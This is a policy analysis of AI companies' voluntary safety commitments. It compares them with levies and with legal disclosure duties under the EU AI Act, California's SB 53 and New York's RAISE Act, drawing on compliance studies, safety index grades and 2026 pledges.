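In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting the model weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing what their models can and can't do. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple the following July.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes/no questions and looked for answers in documents that the 16 companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

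The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The first seven companies averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6 percent. Part of that gap probably arose because all the companies made nearly the same commitments, even though some commitments suited certain companies poorly. For example, a promise to guard model weights is barely relevant to a company that mostly uses other firms' models.

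Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in its summary and 22.9 percent in its results. The difference is due to Palantir, which is among the 11 companies listed in the text as scoring zero but has full marks in the table of scores. Both averages are low, but companies have a fair reason not to describe their security in public. That reason doesn't apply to the next weakest area, rewards for reporting flaws (34.4 percent), because people need to know about a reward for it to attract them.

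On safety data, all 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which also helps sell those models. Only five had published safety evaluations, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government.

A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company did nothing. High scores can be misleading too. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-made sound and images, but half of them made no such models and mostly got the points by default. The study also can't show how much the promises changed what companies did, because a company may have planned to do the same things anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to meet it.

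### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gives more recent grades. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered.

| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- |
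| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | D- |

The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and the experts chose their own weights for the indicators, so another panel might have graded differently. The information-sharing grades may also be slightly too generous, because they reflect whether a company signed voluntary codes and answered the institute's own survey, as well as what it disclosed about its models.

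The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged in some form to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold, and that all four had weakened or dropped the pledge by mid-2026. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. It is reasonable for a company acting alone to worry about its competitors, and that worry is a good argument for a rule that binds them too.

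### Two pledges in the autumn of 2026

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the Accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The Accord creates no legal requirements, but President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

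Seven weeks later, the hosts of COP31, the UN climate talks in Türkiye, launched the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*. It covers clean power for data centres, the measurement of AI's environmental impact, and in-kind help, including better access to computing capacity, data and training for developing countries that want to use AI against climate change. Signatories take on "no new obligations" and can choose extra commitments from a list. They will review progress at each year's climate talks until 2030.

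Signing therefore imposed almost no burden, yet bdnews24.com's *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026) reports that Alibaba was the only big technology company among the 90 endorsers at the launch. Only nine countries signed. Meta, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia didn't answer questions about the pledge, and Amazon pointed to its own climate targets. Türkiye's technology minister gave a slightly different count the same day, of 80 statements of support and 271 specific commitments, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt*.

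Google, Meta and Nvidia had all signed the Accord but have not joined the pledge, most likely because they need the goodwill of an American president who has left the UN climate process more than they need the goodwill of the UN. They could still join, since the pledge stays open until next year's talks.

### How a levy would work

In its 2025 financing plan, the United Nations suggested that a group of large technology platforms give 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of "relevant technology transactions" to the proposed Global Fund for AI. The payment would be a donation, although the United Nations compared it with two compulsory charges.

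If the platforms handle $5 trillion of transactions a year, somewhat less than the world spends on online shopping, a rate of 0.01 percent would raise $500 million a year, and the fund would reach its $3 billion target in six years. A rate of 0.05 percent would raise $2.5 billion a year. At the lower rate, a $20 monthly AI subscription would contribute a fifth of a cent each month.

The result depends almost entirely on which transactions count, and the plan doesn't define them. If the platforms included only cloud computing and AI services, and these came to $1 trillion, the lower rate would raise $100 million a year and the target would take 30 years to reach. It is also unclear how much of each transaction counts. When a shopper buys a $100 lamp through an online marketplace that keeps $15, the contribution could apply to the $100 or the $15.

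One of the plan's two models is the charge on airline tickets that helps to fund Unitaid, an agency that expands access to treatments for diseases such as HIV and malaria. The charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. France, the largest contributor, collects it by law, so airlines cannot opt out. The French charge began at €1 for an economy ticket within Europe and reached €40 for the best seats on long flights.

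In 2010 supporters of Unitaid also launched a voluntary version, MassiveGood, which let travellers add $2 to an online booking. It raised little and closed within about two years. A few large companies might be more reliable than millions of travellers, but the comparison with Unitaid's levy doesn't favour donations.

Universal service funds, the plan's other model, pay for telephone and internet connections in places that operators would otherwise neglect. Governments usually require operators to contribute a share of their revenue. The American fund raises billions of dollars a year, but its rate has climbed from under 6 percent of the revenue it covers in 2000 to more than 35 percent in 2025, largely because customers have moved from long-distance calls to internet services that the charge doesn't cover. The revenue covered by an AI levy could shrink in the same way. If the levy applied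 to API sales, a company could owe less by selling its model as part of an office software subscription instead.

Money raised through a levy can go unspent. A 2013 study for the GSMA, whose members pay these levies, found that more than a third of the 64 universal service funds it examined had not yet paid out anything.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay an annual fee for their own supervision, up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide profit. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in 2025 an EU court ruled that the European Commission had set the method of calculation in the wrong kind of legal act. A platform that makes a loss pays nothing, which would be a serious gap in a levy on AI developers, several of which have lost billions of dollars a year. A levy on transactions would apply to loss-making companies too,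 including those that can least afford it.

### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and access to a model.

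A code of practice from July 2025 sets out the details. Companies don't have to sign it, and Meta declined in 2025, but signing is a recognised way to show compliance. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and, for each new model, a report on its risks. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public usually gets only a summary. Signatories also agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their released models, except those similar to models already shown to be safe.

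California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk. The summary must state how far outside evaluators took part. Developers must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must explain why.

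New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Life Institute also lists Illinois's SB 315 among state laws in force or forthcoming.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar to California |
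| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office | Published | Published |
| Test results | Report to the AI Office, with a public summary where needed | Published summary | Published summary |
| Serious incidents | Reported within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Reported within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Reported within 72 hours |
| Answers to every test question, in a common format | Not required | Not required | Not required |

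California defines incidents narrowly. They include deaths or injuries caused by stolen weights or loss of control, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. An ordinary jailbreak that hurts nobody doesn't count, so a company that warns its competitors about one is making a voluntary contribution.

Whether a contribution is a gift or compliance depends on the company, the model and the recipient. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue releases a model large enough for both laws. Publishing a summary of its risk tests is compliance, but publishing the model's answer to every test question, in the Every Eval Ever format, would be a gift, as would sending the company's EU report to a ministry in Kenya. Free access for evaluators may be a duty if the company has signed the EU code. A company below the revenue threshold that publishes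 a summary of its risk tests is making a gift.

None of these laws requires companies to donate compute. SB 53 instead set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the state would have to pay for.

### Federal law in the United States

Congress doesn't seem to have passed a comparable national law, although members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A draft from a House Republican and a House Democrat would block state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government stop the release of unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

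For now the federal government mostly relies on requests. An executive order asks companies to let officials preview powerful models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing those models in August but didn't publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders can't tell what companies have agreed to show the government.

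Officials can already use export controls to stop a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. But export controls don't give researchers or the public any test results.

### Gift, levy or duty

| | Gift | Levy | Legal duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Low: the company can stop | High once in force, though income varies with sales | High while the law stands |
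| Speed | Days to months | Usually years | Usually years, then fixed deadlines |
| Independence from the giver | Low | High if a public body spends the money | Medium: the company writes the reports |
| Reach across borders | Anywhere the company chooses | The money can go anywhere, but governments prefer to spend it at home | Published data reaches everyone; reports to a regulator may not |
| Risk of evasion | The company can give little and advertise it widely | The company can move sales outside the charge | The company can stay below a threshold or redact too much |

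A levy works well for costs that continue for years, such as evaluators' salaries. But a company's incident records and access to its unreleased models can only come through a legal duty or the company's consent. Voluntary gifts work best when nobody has yet worked out what to require, or when speed matters. For example, a warning about a new jailbreak would come too late if it had to wait for a law.

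The thresholds in these laws will become less effective as training becomes more efficient. If developers learn to build equally capable models with a tenth of the calculations, a model that once needed 2 × 10^26 calculations will need only 2 × 10^25, well below California's threshold. The EU's rule is harder to escape because the EU can designate a model as risky even if it is below the threshold.

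The size of the fine matters as much as the wording. In the earlier example of five companies, each was better off by 5 if it withheld its data. A fine makes sharing the better choice only if the fine times the chance of getting caught is more than 5. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company that makes $10 billion a year. The EU's maximum for the same company is $300 million. A company might risk the California fine to hide a damaging result, but probably not the EU fine.

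### Whether promises lead to law or delay it

Voluntary sharing can make later legislation easier by showing legislators what is practical. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 then made frameworks compulsory for large developers, several of which had already written one. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. A company that already publishes a framework loses little from such a law and gains if its competitors have to do the same work. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and follow one approach across several countries.

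The opposite argument is that a promise makes a problem look solved. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. The companies meant their 2023 commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, but more than three years later Congress has not replaced them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms partly as "police yourselves". The Accord came about two weeks after reports of the Senate draft, but the timing proves little, because Trump already opposed new safety rules and Congress often fails to pass technology laws even when industry does nothing to prevent them.

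Voluntary commitments seem to have both shaped legislation and been used to argue against it. In California, voluntary frameworks came first and lawmakers copied them. In Washington, the president has offered a promise as a reason not to legislate, even though the Accord says its measures may eventually become law.

One test of a company's promise is whether the company supports making it a legal duty. A company that publishes a framework voluntarily but lobbies against a law requiring one probably values the freedom to stop. Legislators can also make promises easier to convert into duties by writing them with a precise action, a deadline and the evidence that would show completion. The House draft could turn legal duties back into voluntary gifts. If Congress blocked the state laws without passing disclosure rules of its own, companies could stop publishing the safety summaries that California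 now requires.
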